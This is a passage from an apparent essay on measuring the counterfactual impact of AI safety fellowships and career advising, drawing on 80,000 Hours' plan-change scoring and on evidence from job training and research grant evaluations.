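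This is the same mistake as crediting BlueDot Impact's 2022 course with the whole rise in the number of its students working on AI safety. Fellowships like MATS would do very well on all three counts. They offer months of intensive support, most of their graduates probably have good jobs, and many were doing something else a year earlier. We should therefore expect alumni to give MATS a lot of credit whether its effect is large or small, so we can't use their praise to tell which it is.

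*Treatment Effect Estimation Using Self-Estimated Counterfactuals Under Varying Conditions* (Mueller and Gaus, 2018), a German study, reports a more favorable result. Mueller and Gaus recruited 800 people online and divided them into 40 trials of 20. In each trial, ten randomly chosen people watched a seven-minute film about organ donation and the other ten did not. Everyone rated either their knowledge of the subject or their attitudes to it. Those who had seen the film then imagined that they had never watched it and rated themselves again.

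This produces two estimates of the film's effect. One is the difference between viewers and nonviewers, and the other is the difference between the viewers' actual and imagined ratings. If D is the gap between them,

D = (actual − imagined ratings of viewers) − (ratings of viewers − ratings of nonviewers),

measured in standard deviations, then D would be zero if people could imagine their own counterfactual perfectly. Across the 40 trials it averaged −0.12, with a confidence interval from −0.32 to 0.08. Viewers slightly underestimated the film's effect, if anything. More educated people did no better than less educated people, and it made no difference whether the two sets of ratings came one after the other or at opposite ends of the questionnaire.

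Viewers' estimates were accurate, although the test was less strict than it looks. The film had a large effect on knowledge (1.27 standard deviations) but a small one on attitudes (0.32), so an error at the far end of the confidence interval would be as big as the whole effect on attitudes, although the average error in the attitude trials alone was only 0.04. The outcomes were also self-ratings, and people may find it easier to predict how they would have rated their knowledge without the film than how much they would have known.

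The more important limitation is that a viewer could probably just remember what they had thought seven minutes earlier. Nothing else had happened in the meantime, so their earlier views were almost identical to the views they would have held otherwise. Two years after a fellowship, a graduate's earlier state is no longer a close match for the counterfactual, so they have to imagine which jobs they would have applied for, who would have hired them and whether they would have lost interest. Mueller and Gaus found in earlier work that people were less accurate about behavior than about attitudes, and they suggest this is because so many other things influence behavior.

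Mueller and Gaus also note that their experiment probably lacked some common sources of bias. People who watch a short film anonymously have little effort to justify and nobody to please, and they may not expect to change. Someone who moved to Berkeley for ten weeks to change careers differs on all these points, and alumni surveys are often not anonymous. So I think the job training results are the better guide to AI safety programs, even though fellows are very different from the people in those experiments and may have thought harder about what they would have done instead. Nobody seems to have tested fellows in the same way.

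### What self-reports are good for

Alumni are well placed to judge things they saw directly, such as whether their mentor turned up, whether they met a collaborator and whether an employer asked about the program in an interview. If 21 people in the 2025 MATS survey credit their mentor's reference and 13 credit one-on-one support from staff, MATS has some guidance on what to protect when money is short, though it should also consider what each costs.

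Open-ended questions can also reveal influences that funders had missed. In 2020, the answers mostly confirmed that Open Philanthropy's list of 34 influences was good. The closest to a surprise was the blog *Wait But Why*, which was important to only a few people.

Answers that count against a program deserve more weight than praise, because gratitude and politeness push people toward praise. Julian Hazell, who works on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, says that a grant and the GovAI fellowship were very important to his career, but that he "probably would've eventually found" his way into the field regardless. If he had only listed his top influences, both would look like reasons he entered the field. His fuller answer suggests that they got him there sooner and made him useful faster. Surveys should ask when someone would have taken the same step without the program, as well as whether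 it helped.

They should also ask for a number. Smith and colleagues are critical of the questions evaluators use now, but they think that better ones, based partly on research into how people report their expectations, have "some hope" of measuring effects. An evaluator could ask each graduate with an AI safety job for the percent chance that they would hold such a job today if the program had turned them down. If pᵢ is the answer from graduate i, the program's estimated number of additional entrants is the sum of

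1 − pᵢ

over all those graduates. Suppose five graduates answer 95%, 90%, 80%, 50% and 20%. The program would then have added 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.50 + 0.80 = 1.65 people to the field. This may still be wrong, but unlike "possibly" and "probably" it means the same thing in every survey, and readers can see how much it depends on one or two people.

Asking before the program starts would be better still, because hindsight can't then affect people's accounts of their plans. BlueDot Impact could separate the 20 newcomers from the other 85 only because it had kept their application forms. A program could ask every applicant, before making any decisions, how likely they are to be working in AI safety in two years if it rejects them. Applicants might adjust their answers to improve their chances, so the organizers should collect the answers separately and promise that reviewers won't see them.

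Two years later, the program could look up the people it rejected and compare their forecasts with what they did. If about 60% of those who gave themselves a 60% chance of finding a job in the field had found one, there would be some reason to trust the forecasts of the people it admitted. If the forecasts were far off, the program would have learned that such estimates are unreliable. The check would take one extra question and a few days of searching.

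## How do career advisers score a change of plan?

Career advisers can't look up the jobs of a graduating class, and many of the people they help have only read some articles or had one call. 80,000 Hours therefore asked its users whether its advice had changed their plans, and counted those who said yes. It later weighted each change by how much good it seemed likely to do, and then replaced the weighted total with two other measures. Staff designed each version to fix faults in the one before, but the scores still depended on someone's opinion of how much a career matters and how much the advice influenced it. An outsider who questioned some of the people whose changes were rated highest estimated that 80,000 Hours had overstated its impact by a factor of two.

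### A shift of 20 percentage points

80,000 Hours' *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness* gives the original definition of a "significant plan change" as a shift of at least 20 percentage points in how likely someone thought they were to pursue a particular mission, cause or next step. The person had to attribute the shift to 80,000 Hours, and staff had to be able to point to the information that caused it. For example, someone who expected to go to medical school with 55% probability and law school with 45% would just qualify if they read an article and moved to 75% and 25%. In practice, staff also counted anyone whose first choice had changed.

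By December 2013 staff had found 107 cases. A user survey supplied 58 of them, an evaluation of coaching 20 and a blog post 19, and staff already knew of the other 10. They then estimated how much work the advice had redirected, assuming that people make a major career decision every four years:

107 × 0.2 × 4 = 85.6 years of work.

80,000 Hours had used about 13 years of its team's labor to achieve this. But the calculation is only as accurate as the probabilities people state. The reader who moved from 55% to 75% would probably have gone to medical school even without the article, and few people can estimate their own chances to within 20 percentage points.

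Staff checked ten randomly chosen cases by writing up what had happened and asking each person to correct the account. This would catch errors in the account, but not a person's mistaken belief about what they would otherwise have done. Staff thought they were more likely to have overstated their influence than understated it, partly because about a quarter of the 107 people knew staff personally.

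### A statement from the user

In 2015 staff dropped the 20-point threshold because the shift in probability was hard to measure and didn't match what people normally mean by changing their plans. The threshold also technically included people who went from 80% to 100% sure of the same option, though staff had never counted them. 80,000 Hours' *New definition of a significant plan change* describes the replacement, which counted a change if someone said that 80,000 Hours had caused them to change their intended career path in a way they thought would increase their lifetime impact.

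People now counted as having changed their plans if they moved from mathematics to economics within academia or settled on a path after being undecided, but not if they only became more confident in an existing decision. People who kept the same job could count by giving away more of their income. Staff initially required an extra 20%, then lowered this to 10% in October 2015.

80,000 Hours treated its total impact as

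number of plan changes × average value of a plan change.

Staff would count plan changes every month and estimate their value, including how many would have happened anyway, every year or two. This made the monthly count easy to produce, but it now measured what people said they intended to do. 80,000 Hours (2016) lists Frances Ding, a Harvard undergraduate, among its highest-rated changes. She had planned to go to medical school and now hoped to use her background in neurobiology for AI safety, but said she wasn't sure what that would look like.

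People who intend to work in a field may not end up with jobs in it. The same review reports 46 people with relevant technical training who wanted to work on AI safety and had changed their plans because of 80,000 Hours. It mentions two who had taken jobs, one at a leading AI company and the other at a research center in Cambridge. Many of the rest may still have been studying, so it was too early to judge how many would go on to work on AI safety.

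### Adding weights

A simple count gives an organization credit for collecting many small changes. To avoid this, staff began in October 2015 to rate each change 0.1, 1 or 10 by how much additional good they expected to result from it. 80,000 Hours' *Update on number of significant plan changes* describes typical cases:

- 10: someone who, largely because of 80,000 Hours, went to work at a highly effective organization or began giving it more than $100,000 a year
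- 1: someone who pledged a tenth of their income to effective charities, or took a quantitative graduate degree in order to work on a pressing problem
- 0.1: someone who moved to a job that would build their skills, with less sign that they would use them on such a problem

By the end of 2015 there were 453 changes. The text of the update gives their weighted total as 606.6, but this is almost certainly a typing error, because the yearly figures add up to 600.6, as do the separate figures for online content, coaching and other causes. The update also lists only 100 changes for 2013 and 2014 together, fewer than the 107 that staff had already reported by December 2013. 80,000 Hours explains that it had discarded some earlier cases and moved people who later made a bigger change into the later year. Growth rates calculated by comparing reports are therefore unreliable.

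In 2016, the weighting worked as staff intended. Staff recorded about 1,400 changes, four times as many as the year before, but the weighted total only tripled, to a little over 900. The average change was worth about 0.65 points, compared with 1.3 for all changes up to 2015. Most of the new changes were small, which the count alone would not have shown.

Staff later added ratings of 100 and 1,000 because they thought the best changes deserved more than the existing maximum of 10. They also dropped 0.1 from the published totals and introduced negative ratings for people whose careers they had made worse. In its review of 2018, 80,000 Hours explains that a rating combined two judgments: how likely the change was to happen anyway, and how much more good the person would do as a result. To account for the likelihood, staff might take off 80% or more in one case and 20% or less in another. If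 two raters disagreed that much about the same change, their ratings would differ at least fourfold from this judgment alone.

One of the review's examples of a change rated 100 is Cullen, a Harvard law student who had planned either to practice corporate law and donate much of the income or to work on environmental or prison law. An adviser suggested AI policy and made introductions, which led to an internship and then a part-time job at the research institute GovAI. Cullen and the staff both thought this path would have been quite unlikely without 80,000 Hours. Even if they were right, Cullen was still in law school, so the rating was mostly a forecast of how good a researcher Cullen would become.

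The published criteria for the two judgments also didn't require raters to account for displacement, though a rater could do so when judging how much more good the person does. Half of the 32 changes rated 10 in 2015 and 2016 were moves to organizations in the effective altruism movement, and a commenter on a later review pointed out that people compete for such jobs.

### How one rating changes the total

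Suppose that in one year an adviser records 60 plan changes rated 1, and also records that Priya, a physicist, has joined an AI safety team. The rater has to decide what score to give her change.

| Priya's rating | Total for the year | Priya's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 2% |
| 10 | 70 | 14% |
| 100 | 160 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1,060 | 94% |

Priya's rating of 100 is more than the other 60 people's ratings combined. Rating her one step lower would cut the year's total by more than half, even though her career and the adviser's work would be the same.

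The real totals were nearly as lopsided. By the end of 2018, 80,000 Hours had recorded the following changes, before subtracting downgrades and negative cases.

| Rating | Changes | Points | Share of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,986 | 1,986 | 31% |
| 10 | 133 | 1,330 | 21% |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 16% |

About 1% of the changes produced nearly half the points. The only change rated 1,000 dates from 2017, and without it 80,000 Hours' total would have grown by 31% in 2018 instead of falling. Staff thought the weights should be even further apart, since they believed a typical change rated 100 was worth more than 100 times one rated 1. That may well be true, but it would make the total depend even more on a few judgments.

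Raters can also become stricter or more lenient without noticing. The number of changes that 80,000 Hours rated 10 fell from 50 in 2017 to 38 in 2018. Staff later realized that they had applied a tougher standard, and estimated that the 2018 figure was about 20% too low. The correct number would then be around 47, so most of the apparent fall came from stricter scoring.

### Checking the claims

Staff reviewed new plan changes every week and often contacted people for more detail. They lowered a rating if they learned that someone had not followed through. By the end of 2018 they had downgraded nine changes once rated 10, seven of them that year. That is about 7% of the 133, which is low for people changing careers, though many of the changes were recent.

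Ajeya Cotra, a senior research analyst at Coefficient Giving, contacted some of the people behind the top plan changes in 80,000 Hours' 2018 review and asked in more detail what they would have done without the organization. According to 80,000 Hours' *Our mistakes*, some of them said it had played a significantly smaller role than it had claimed. Cotra estimated that the 2018 evaluation had overstated the organization's impact on the tracked changes by a factor of two.

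Staff then reexamined their earlier cases and found that five changes they had rated 100 or higher failed the new standard. If all five were among the 21 in the table above, almost a quarter of the top group failed. Even if one of them was the change rated 1,000, and all five lost every point, the total would fall by only 1,400, or a little over a fifth. A twofold overstatement therefore means that many changes that kept their rating were also worth less than staff had thought. 80,000 Hours was unsure how large the correction should be, but believed its new standard was similar to Cotra's.

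Its main explanation was that staff had been too quick to believe that they had changed the long-term direction of someone's career, especially when the person already had ties to the effective altruism community, which often helps people change careers in other ways. Staff had also overvalued getting people to start work sooner. For example, if an adviser persuades a doctoral student to join a safety team two years early, the field gains two years of work but loses whatever the student would have learned in that time. Staff had not properly subtracted that loss.

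The form of the question can change the estimate considerably. Michael Page, a lawyer, left a job that let him donate large sums. In 2016 he told 80,000 Hours that without its advice there was a 75% chance he would still be in that career, and a 50% chance he would be in it five years later. If the chance fell steadily from 75% to 50%, the advice gained him about 0.625 × 5 = 3.1 years of other work over those five years alone. In its review of 2018, 80,000 Hours reports his estimate as two years. Both are reasonable guesses, but the first is over 50% higher.

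Cotra's correction affected whether 80,000 Hours was worth the staff time it took. The 2018 review calculated that every 100 points had taken 0.45 years of staff time, and argued that a typical change rated 100 gave a top cause at least one more year of similarly effective work. On those figures, the benefit was more than double the staff time. If the points were twice as high as they should have been, 100 correctly scored points would have taken 0.9 years, and the benefit would barely exceed that.

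Harm was harder to find, and by the end of 2018 staff had given only five negative ratings and 2,140 positive ones. People whose careers suffered had less reason to stay in touch, and some may not have recognized the harm for years. In a call before 2019, an adviser was too relaxed about the risks of some biological research, and the person they were advising later regretted publishing work that might contribute to dangerous technologies. Because publishing was a way to advance that person's career, the case could easily have looked like a success at first.

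### The two measures from 2019

Staff spent about one person-year in 2019 building two systems to replace the points. One is an in-depth review of the few changes that account for most of the expected value. Its unit is the discounted impact-adjusted peak year, or DIPY. A DIPY is a year of work at the height of someone's career, adjusted for how much good the work does and discounted if it is in the future.

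As a simplified example, suppose advice gives the field two additional peak years from one researcher, a rater judges the work to be as valuable as the benchmark (a weight of 1), and the discount is 20%. The result is 2 × 1 × 0.8 = 1.6 DIPYs. A rater who thinks AI safety is five times as important would get 8. Years are easier to discuss than points, and the separate steps show where raters disagree, but the weight for impact can still vary more than everything else in the calculation.

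For 2018 and 2019, staff estimated 6.5 DIPYs per full-time staff member for the website, 4.1 for the podcast, 3.8 for advising, 2.9 for the job board and 2.5 for headhunting. They warned that none of these figures was robust. The staff member who ran the evaluations until late 2022 later said that the measure lagged by years, took hundreds of hours to compile and captured only a small part of the organization's impact. Raters often disagreed with each other and with their own earlier ratings. Most of the evidence came from interviews by 80,000 Hours' own staff, and the people interviewed may not have wanted to disappoint them. Outsiders couldn't check the evidence because the case studies were confidential.

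The other measure, the criteria-based plan change, needs far less judgment. Someone qualifies if they have taken a different job or graduate course and there was at least a 30% chance that they would not have done so without 80,000 Hours. This fixes the biggest weakness of the 2015 definition, which was that an intention was enough to qualify.

80,000 Hours' review of 2020 reports 188 criteria-based changes and 11 top plan changes (12 added, minus one that no longer met the criteria). In the 2022 user survey, 1,021 people said 80,000 Hours had increased their impact, and staff identified 266 of them (26%) as criteria-based changes. Staff judged 19 of the 266 to be the most impressive cases and 69 to be moderately impressive.

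The 30% threshold discards useful information. If each of the 266 people had exactly a 30% chance of not making the move without 80,000 Hours, then 80,000 Hours caused about 80 of the moves. If each had a 100% chance, it caused all 266. Adding up the individual probabilities, as in the example of the five graduates, would give one number within that range.

The 26% is also not a success rate, because everyone in the denominator had already said that 80,000 Hours helped them. The count also depends on how staff recruit respondents. For one of its user surveys, 80,000 Hours contacted people it had already rated as plan changes, and team leaders wrote personally to people their programs had influenced. This is a good way to find successes, but the count can rise because staff sent more messages. It can also fall for reasons unrelated to the advice. When staff removed a newsletter sign-up from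 the homepage in 2019, sign-ups fell by about 40% for eight months. 80,000 Hours thinks this may have made its evaluation worse, since people who have changed their plans are much more likely to complete the survey if they get the newsletter.

### What 80,000 Hours reports now

The person who ran the evaluations concluded that no single measure was strong enough to guide decisions, and used several sources together, including surveys by other organizations. Public reviews changed accordingly. 80,000 Hours (2023) opens its summary of 2021 and 2022 with growth in engagement. Podcast listening time had doubled since 2020, and clicks on job vacancies and one-on-one calls had each tripled.

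In early 2025, 80,000 Hours decided to focus its proactive effort on helping people make the arrival of highly capable AI go well. Its review of 2023 to mid-2025 gives no total for plan changes. It instead reports 578,733 hours of engagement with its content in 2024, 30% more than in 2022, along with 1,317 advising calls and an average usefulness rating of 6.03 out of 7. The review still uses the phrase "plan change", but mainly to label stories about individuals, including Neel Nanda. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that the review's brevity makes it more positive than it would otherwise be.

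These figures are much harder to dispute than a rating of 100, but they measure engagement, which comes before any change of plan. A user can spend ten hours on the podcast and rate a call 7 out of 7 without changing their plans, so growth in engagement is weak evidence that more people entered AI safety. This matters more now that the focus has shifted to AI, because a funder interested in AI safety can't tell from these totals how many of the hours or calls led to work in the field.

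Job placements come closer to an outcome. 80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who had found a job or other opportunity through its job board in 2024, and thought the true number could be up to three times as high. According to its *Half-year update* for the second half of 2025, staff then surveyed 91 organizations that use the board and learned of about 181 new placements. Among the 45 organizations that gave usable answers, applicants from the board made up about 21% of top candidates. The board had also sent them more weak candidates than in 2024.

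Surveying employers avoids relying on reports from grateful users. But a vacancy usually appears in several places, so some of the 181 people would have found the same job without the board, and the survey results don't show how many. The placements also include fellowships such as MATS, so MATS can later count the same person again. For its separate headhunting service, the organization uses a stricter test, looking for hires the employer had not been considering.

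### Scores at other organizations

Future Academy, a fellowship that an organization called Impact Academy ran, took its scoring partly from 80,000 Hours' weighted plan changes. Its organizers rated each fellow's expected career contribution before and after the program, then multiplied the increase by the part of it they attributed to the program:

score = (rating after − rating before) × part due to the program.

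In their example, an imaginary fellow starts with a rating of 2, because she may have a valuable career but is unlikely to choose one of the paths the organizers consider most important. By the end she is applying for a junior job on one of those paths, and they rate her 10. She and the organizers attribute 10% of the change to the program, so the score is (10 − 2) × 0.1 = 0.8.

Three separate numbers are easier to check than a single rating, and the 10% is modest. The score still depends heavily on that estimate, since raising it to 30% would triple the score to 2.4. It is also unclear what the 10% means. It could be the chance that she would not have changed her plans without the program, in which case 0.8 is the program's expected effect. It could instead be the program's share of the credit, in which case the score has the same limitation as Daniel's one-third shares. The rating of 10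 is also a forecast, because she has only applied for a job.

Animal Advocacy Careers (AAC), which helps people find work at animal charities, has a more concrete unit. Since 2021 it has counted impact-adjusted career changes (ICAPs) instead of simple career changes. One ICAP is the value of bringing a top candidate "from seemingly nowhere" into an average job at a high-impact animal charity. To calculate the total, AAC considers how many people changed careers after using its services, how likely they were to enter the animal advocacy movement anyway, and how much they contribute to it.

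Suppose one program places 40 junior staff who each had an 80% chance of entering anyway, and whose jobs are worth half as much as the average one. Another places five directors who had a 30% chance of entering anyway, in jobs worth three times the average:

- junior staff: 40 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 4 ICAPs
- directors: 5 × 0.7 × 3 = 10.5 ICAPs

The program for junior staff would lead eight to one by number of placements, but the program for directors scores more ICAPs. AAC says ICAPs have been especially helpful for comparisons like this because they show which programs fill the hardest vacancies and which mostly reach people who were already considering a move. The ranking still depends on the rater's estimates. If the rater judged that the directors had an 80% chance of entering anyway, their program would score only 3 ICAPs and rank below the one for junior staff.

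## What did evaluations of job training, scholarships and grants find?

Plan-change scores depend on someone's opinion of what would have happened without the advice. Researchers who study job training and research grants have tested such opinions against comparison groups. In one trial of job training, more than two thirds of the trainees' rise in earnings would have happened anyway. Economists who tried to get the same answer without the trial's control group often failed, and some of their estimates suggested that the program had done harm. A French experiment found that participants gained partly at the expense of people outside the program. The sizes of these effects are a poor guide to the effects of AI safety fellowships, but evaluators of fellowships could easily make the same mistakes.

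### A job program with a real control group

One of the experiments that Smith and colleagues used to check participants' own assessments was the National Supported Work Demonstration. In the mid-1970s, it offered temporary jobs to Americans with very poor prospects, including women on long-term welfare, former drug addicts, former offenders and high school dropouts. Participants worked in small crews for 9 to 18 months and met often with a counselor. The organizers randomly chose which qualified applicants got a place, and those they turned away formed the control group.

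LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, first calculated the effect from the trial. In 1979, women offered a place earned $4,670 on average and women turned away earned $3,819, a difference of $851. For men, the difference in 1978 was $886, with a standard error of $476, so even the trial measured their gain only roughly. All amounts are in 1982 dollars.

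LaLonde then set aside the control group and estimated the effect again using comparison groups from two national surveys, as an economist without a trial would have had to do. The table shows some of his results. The growth columns compare how much each group's earnings rose after 1975, which allows for their different starting levels.

| Comparison group | Men, gap in later earnings | Men, gap in growth | Women, gap in later earnings | Women, gap in growth |
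|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants turned away at random | $886 | $847 | $851 | $833 |
| Heads of household in a panel survey | −$15,578 | $425 | −$3,357 | $3,097 |
| People in a survey linked to Social Security records | −$8,870 | $1,714 | −$3,363 | $3,578 |
| Panel members out of work (and, for women, on welfare) | $697 | $242 | $3,057 | $3,145 |

The large negative figures arise because the trainees had been much poorer than typical survey members long before the program began. LaLonde adjusted for this using every characteristic he had, including earlier earnings. The estimates for men were then −$1,228 using the heads of household as the comparison group and −$805 using the Social Security group. Neither was precise, but an economist without the trial's results could easily have concluded that the program lowered men's earnings.

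The women in the bottom row were more misleading because they looked like a good comparison group. They had earned $937 in 1975, compared with $895 for the trainees. LaLonde used this group to estimate the effect in seven ways, and every estimate was between $2,915 and $3,145, more than three times the true figure. He saw no way for a researcher without the trial's results to tell that these estimates were wrong.

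Between 1975 and 1979, the women whom the trial had turned away increased their earnings by $2,942, and the women from the survey by only $665. Those in the trial had applied to a job program, so they were probably ready to go back to work, which the surveys had not measured. They were also about seven years younger on average.

An evaluator could make the same mistake with a fellowship by comparing fellows with LinkedIn users of the same age, degree and employer. Hardly any of those users would be trying to enter AI safety, so nearly every fellow who later worked in the field would seem to have entered it because of the fellowship.

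### The dip before enrollment

The women's earnings in the trial fell from about $850 two years before the program to about $390 the year before it, and the men's fell from $2,860 to $1,472. Economists call this drop before training Ashenfelter's dip, after Orley Ashenfelter, who described it in 1978. It has appeared repeatedly in groups of trainees since 1964.

People often sign up for training because they have just lost a job or had a bad year, and a program's entry rules can further lower participants' average earnings before the program. To qualify for supported work, women on welfare had to be unemployed and to have worked no more than three of the previous six months. Many participants would have found work again without help, so their earnings would rise after the program even if it taught them nothing.

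A before-and-after comparison counts the recovery from the earnings dip as part of the program's effect. Trainee women earned $3,775 more in 1979 than in 1975, but the control group's earnings rose by $2,942, which is 78% as much. For men, the control group's rise was 71% of the trainees'. Comparing the trainees' growth with that of ordinary workers also includes the recovery, because ordinary workers had no dip to recover from. This is a likely reason why the gaps in growth between trainee women and ordinary workers are about four times too large.

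Fellowship applicants have something similar to the dip in income before job training, although it concerns their careers more than their income. They apply when they have already decided to change direction but have not yet done so. Suppose a consultant decides in January to work on AI safety, starts a fellowship in June and joins a safety nonprofit in December. If an evaluator compares her situation in May with her situation the next year, the fellowship gets credit for everything that followed from her January decision. The 85 students who came to BlueDot Impact's 2022 course already wanting an AI safety career were in the same position.

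Some applicants will also have just failed to find a job in the field. Those who were simply unlucky might well have succeeded on the next attempt. A program could ask applicants when they decided to enter the field and how many AI safety jobs they have applied for in the past year. The answers would not show what applicants would have done without the program, but they would help an evaluator compare them with people at the same stage.

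### The dispute over matching

Economists have argued ever since about whether better methods could have given LaLonde the right answer. In 1999, Dehejia and Wahba reanalyzed his data on men using propensity scores, which are estimates of the probability that a person with certain characteristics would be in the program. The evaluator compares trainees with outsiders who have similar scores and discards everyone else, so thousands of men with steady jobs no longer distort the result. Dehejia and Wahba got estimates close to the trial's and concluded that the method worked.

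However, they had also changed the sample. They wanted to match men on their earnings in both 1974 and 1975, and only 185 of LaLonde's 297 male trainees had data for both years. In this smaller sample, the trial's estimated effect was $1,794, about twice the original $886. Smith and Todd later applied modern methods to LaLonde's original male sample and could not reproduce the trial's result.

*Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) repeated the exercise with a wide range of methods. With the smaller sample and the Social Security group, several methods came close to the trial's $1,794. With heads of household from the panel survey, the estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420. When the second comparison was limited to men who resembled the trainees, the trial gave an effect of $306, and every other method gave a negative one.

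Imbens and Xu also ran a placebo test, which applies the same methods to an outcome that the program can't have affected. They used earnings in 1975, before the training began, so a valid method should find an effect of about zero. The trial did, but every method that used survey groups found that the training had greatly reduced 1975 earnings. Imbens and Xu conclude that Dehejia and Wahba's sample and the Social Security group were an unusually favorable combination, which may have given researchers too much confidence in matching.

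Matching can still work if evaluators have measured whatever determines who joins. Imbens and Xu also reanalyzed a study of Massachusetts lottery players, which compared people who had won prizes of different sizes. The study had data on earnings for six years before the win, and it passed the placebo tests. Evaluators of a fellowship would need a comparable record of people's interest in AI safety, which is hard to reconstruct from job titles and degrees. They could at least run a placebo test, for example by matching fellows to other people without using what anyone had written about AI safety before the fellows applied, then checking whether the two groups had written similar amounts. If the fellows had written far more, the groups already differed, and a comparison of their later jobs would not be reliable.

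### When rejected applicants train elsewhere

Randomization makes the two groups alike at the start, but people in the control group can still get help elsewhere. In the trial of training under the US Job Training Partnership Act, many of them found other courses. Because of this substitution, the trial compared the program with whatever else was available rather than with no training.

Suppose that a share a of the admitted group gets training, that a share c of the rejected group gets equally good training elsewhere, and that training raises the chance of a job by e. The difference in outcomes between the two groups will be

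(a − c) × e.

Suppose a fellowship raises the chance of getting an AI safety job by 20 percentage points. If 95% of admitted applicants attend and 35% of rejected applicants find an equivalent fellowship, admission raises the chance by (0.95 − 0.35) × 20 = 12 points. A funder deciding whether to close this one fellowship should use the 12-point figure, because it accounts for applicants who would find an equivalent elsewhere. A funder judging fellowships in general should use the 20-point figure.

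Some evaluators exclude unsuccessful applicants who found a substitute elsewhere. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (Stavropoulou and Viney, 2026) studied people who applied to the UK Medical Research Council for early-career awards between 2006 and 2016. It compared 408 winners with unsuccessful finalists, and weighted the data so that the two groups had similar ages, publications and earlier funding. It excluded 45 of the 451 unsuccessful finalists (10%) because they had won an early-career award from another funder.

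Leaving out the 45 is reasonable if the aim is to compare having an award with having none. But they were probably among the strongest unsuccessful finalists, and they show what some winners would have done if the Council had turned them down. Excluding them therefore makes the Council's own awards look more important than they were.

Substitution is probably common in AI safety, because someone who narrowly misses a place at MATS is a good candidate for other fellowships. A small difference in outcomes between fellows and near-miss applicants would therefore not show that fellowships are useless.

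### Jobs that someone else would have taken

Random assignment also fails to detect displacement if the two groups compete for the same jobs. Suppose a town has 100 job seekers and 20 vacancies, which employers will fill with or without a training program. The program helps 50 of the job seekers, and 14 of them (28%) find jobs, compared with 6 of the other 50 (12%). A standard trial would therefore show an effect of 16 points. But 20 people have jobs, the same number as without the program. The program raised its participants' chances by 8 points and lowered everyone else's by 8 points, and the trial's estimate is the sum of the two.

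Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, designed an experiment that could detect displacement. They studied a program that helped young, educated job seekers in France look for work. For each of 235 local labor markets, they randomly set the share of eligible people who would be offered help at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, then randomly chose who would get the offer. They could then compare people who weren't offered help in markets where many others were to similar people in markets where nobody was. In the example above, the first group would have a 12% chance of a job and the second a 20% chance, so displacement would lower the first group's chance by 8 percentage points.

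Crépon and colleagues found that people offered help were significantly more likely to have a stable job after eight months. But this advantage did not last, and it came partly at the expense of eligible job seekers who had received no help. This displacement was worst where participants competed mainly with other educated workers and where jobs were scarce. Overall, the program seems to have had very little net benefit.

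AI safety fellows also compete mainly with other educated people, often for a small number of junior research posts. The French result applies most to the parts of a fellowship that help people get hired, such as references and introductions, and least to training in skills that no other applicant has.

The French design would be hard to repeat in AI safety because researchers move between countries and apply to the same few employers, so there aren't 235 separate job markets to compare. Evaluators would have to rely on employers' accounts of who else they shortlisted.

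### How long to wait

The year an evaluator measures outcomes can matter as much as the comparison group. In 1977, when the supported work program still employed many of the women in LaLonde's sample, participants earned $4,625 more than the control group. The gap fell to $1,641 in 1978 and $851 in 1979. An evaluation that stopped in 1977 would have reported more than five times the 1979 effect, because the program itself was paying the wages. MATS has the same problem when it counts fellows who are still on its paid extension.

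Other programs look worse at first. In *What Works?*, Card, Kluve and Weber (2018) combined estimates from more than 200 studies of government employment programs. They found that the average effect was close to zero in the short run and became more positive two to three years after people finished. Programs that built skills had larger average gains. The delay may occur because people can't look for work as hard while they are in training, and their new skills take time to help them.

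Evaluators should therefore expect the effects of different kinds of help to change differently over time. Introductions and references may lead to jobs quickly, but their effect may fade as other people find similar jobs on their own. The effect of learning to do research may grow. A single survey six months after a fellowship could overstate the lasting effect of introductions and references and miss the effect of learning to do research.

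Card and colleagues also found larger effects among women and the long-term unemployed. People with worse prospects had more to gain, which supports the concern about cream-skimming. But results for the long-term unemployed are weak evidence about physicists who know little about AI safety.

The effects were also more likely to be positive in a recession. This may be consistent with the French finding that displacement is worse when jobs are scarce, although the two seem to conflict. If participants take jobs from other people, the gap between participants and nonparticipants can be large in a recession even though total employment has barely changed. In studies that compare participants only with nonparticipants in the same market, that gap would look like success.

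### Grants that people barely won or lost

Research grants are closer to fellowships than job training is, because both choose a few strong applicants from many. Dutch researchers who have recently finished a doctorate can apply for an early-career grant of €250,000. Review committees rank the applications and fund those above a cutoff. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, compared people just above the cutoff with people just below it, whose reviews were nearly as good. (The Matthew effect is the tendency of early success to bring more success.)

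| Outcome | Just below the cutoff | Just above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Were full professors 10–16 years later | 19% | 28% |

After eight years, the narrow winners had also received about €180,000 more in later grants than the narrow losers, not counting the original €250,000. But they had not published more papers or received more citations. A grant can therefore have a large effect on someone's career without any measurable effect on their research.

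The winners were more likely to apply again and more likely to succeed when they did. About 44% of the winners who applied for a mid-career grant won one (26 of 59), compared with 25% of the losers who applied (10 of 40). If the losers had applied as often as the winners but kept their lower success rate, about 15% of them would have won, closing 5 of the 16 percentage points between the groups. If they had applied at their actual rate but succeeded as often as the winners, about 18% would have won, closing 8 points. Closing the remaining 3 points would require both changes.

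Bol and colleagues suggest that the earlier grant may have impressed reviewers, or that the money may have given winners time to write better proposals. They also found that most of the losers who didn't apply again had stayed in academia and in the country, so discouragement may be why many of them didn't reapply.

Research on other funders has found weaker effects. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, a replication using 109,624 applications to 14 funding programs in Europe and North America, found that 26% of early-career grant winners later won another grant, compared with 15% of unsuccessful applicants. Near the cutoff, the figures were 20% and 18%, and the estimated effect of the grant was about 3 points. The other 8 points of the original gap were due to selection. Winners did not get better reviews the next time, so most of the effect came from winners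 being more likely to apply again.

Some fellowships appear to have larger effects on entry into research careers. According to *The Impact of Postdoctoral Fellowships on a Future Independent Career*, postdoctoral fellowships from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) raised the chance of later winning an NIH research award by 6.3 to 8.2 percentage points, and the chance of winning an R01, the grant that usually marks an independent career, by 4.6 to 6.1 points.

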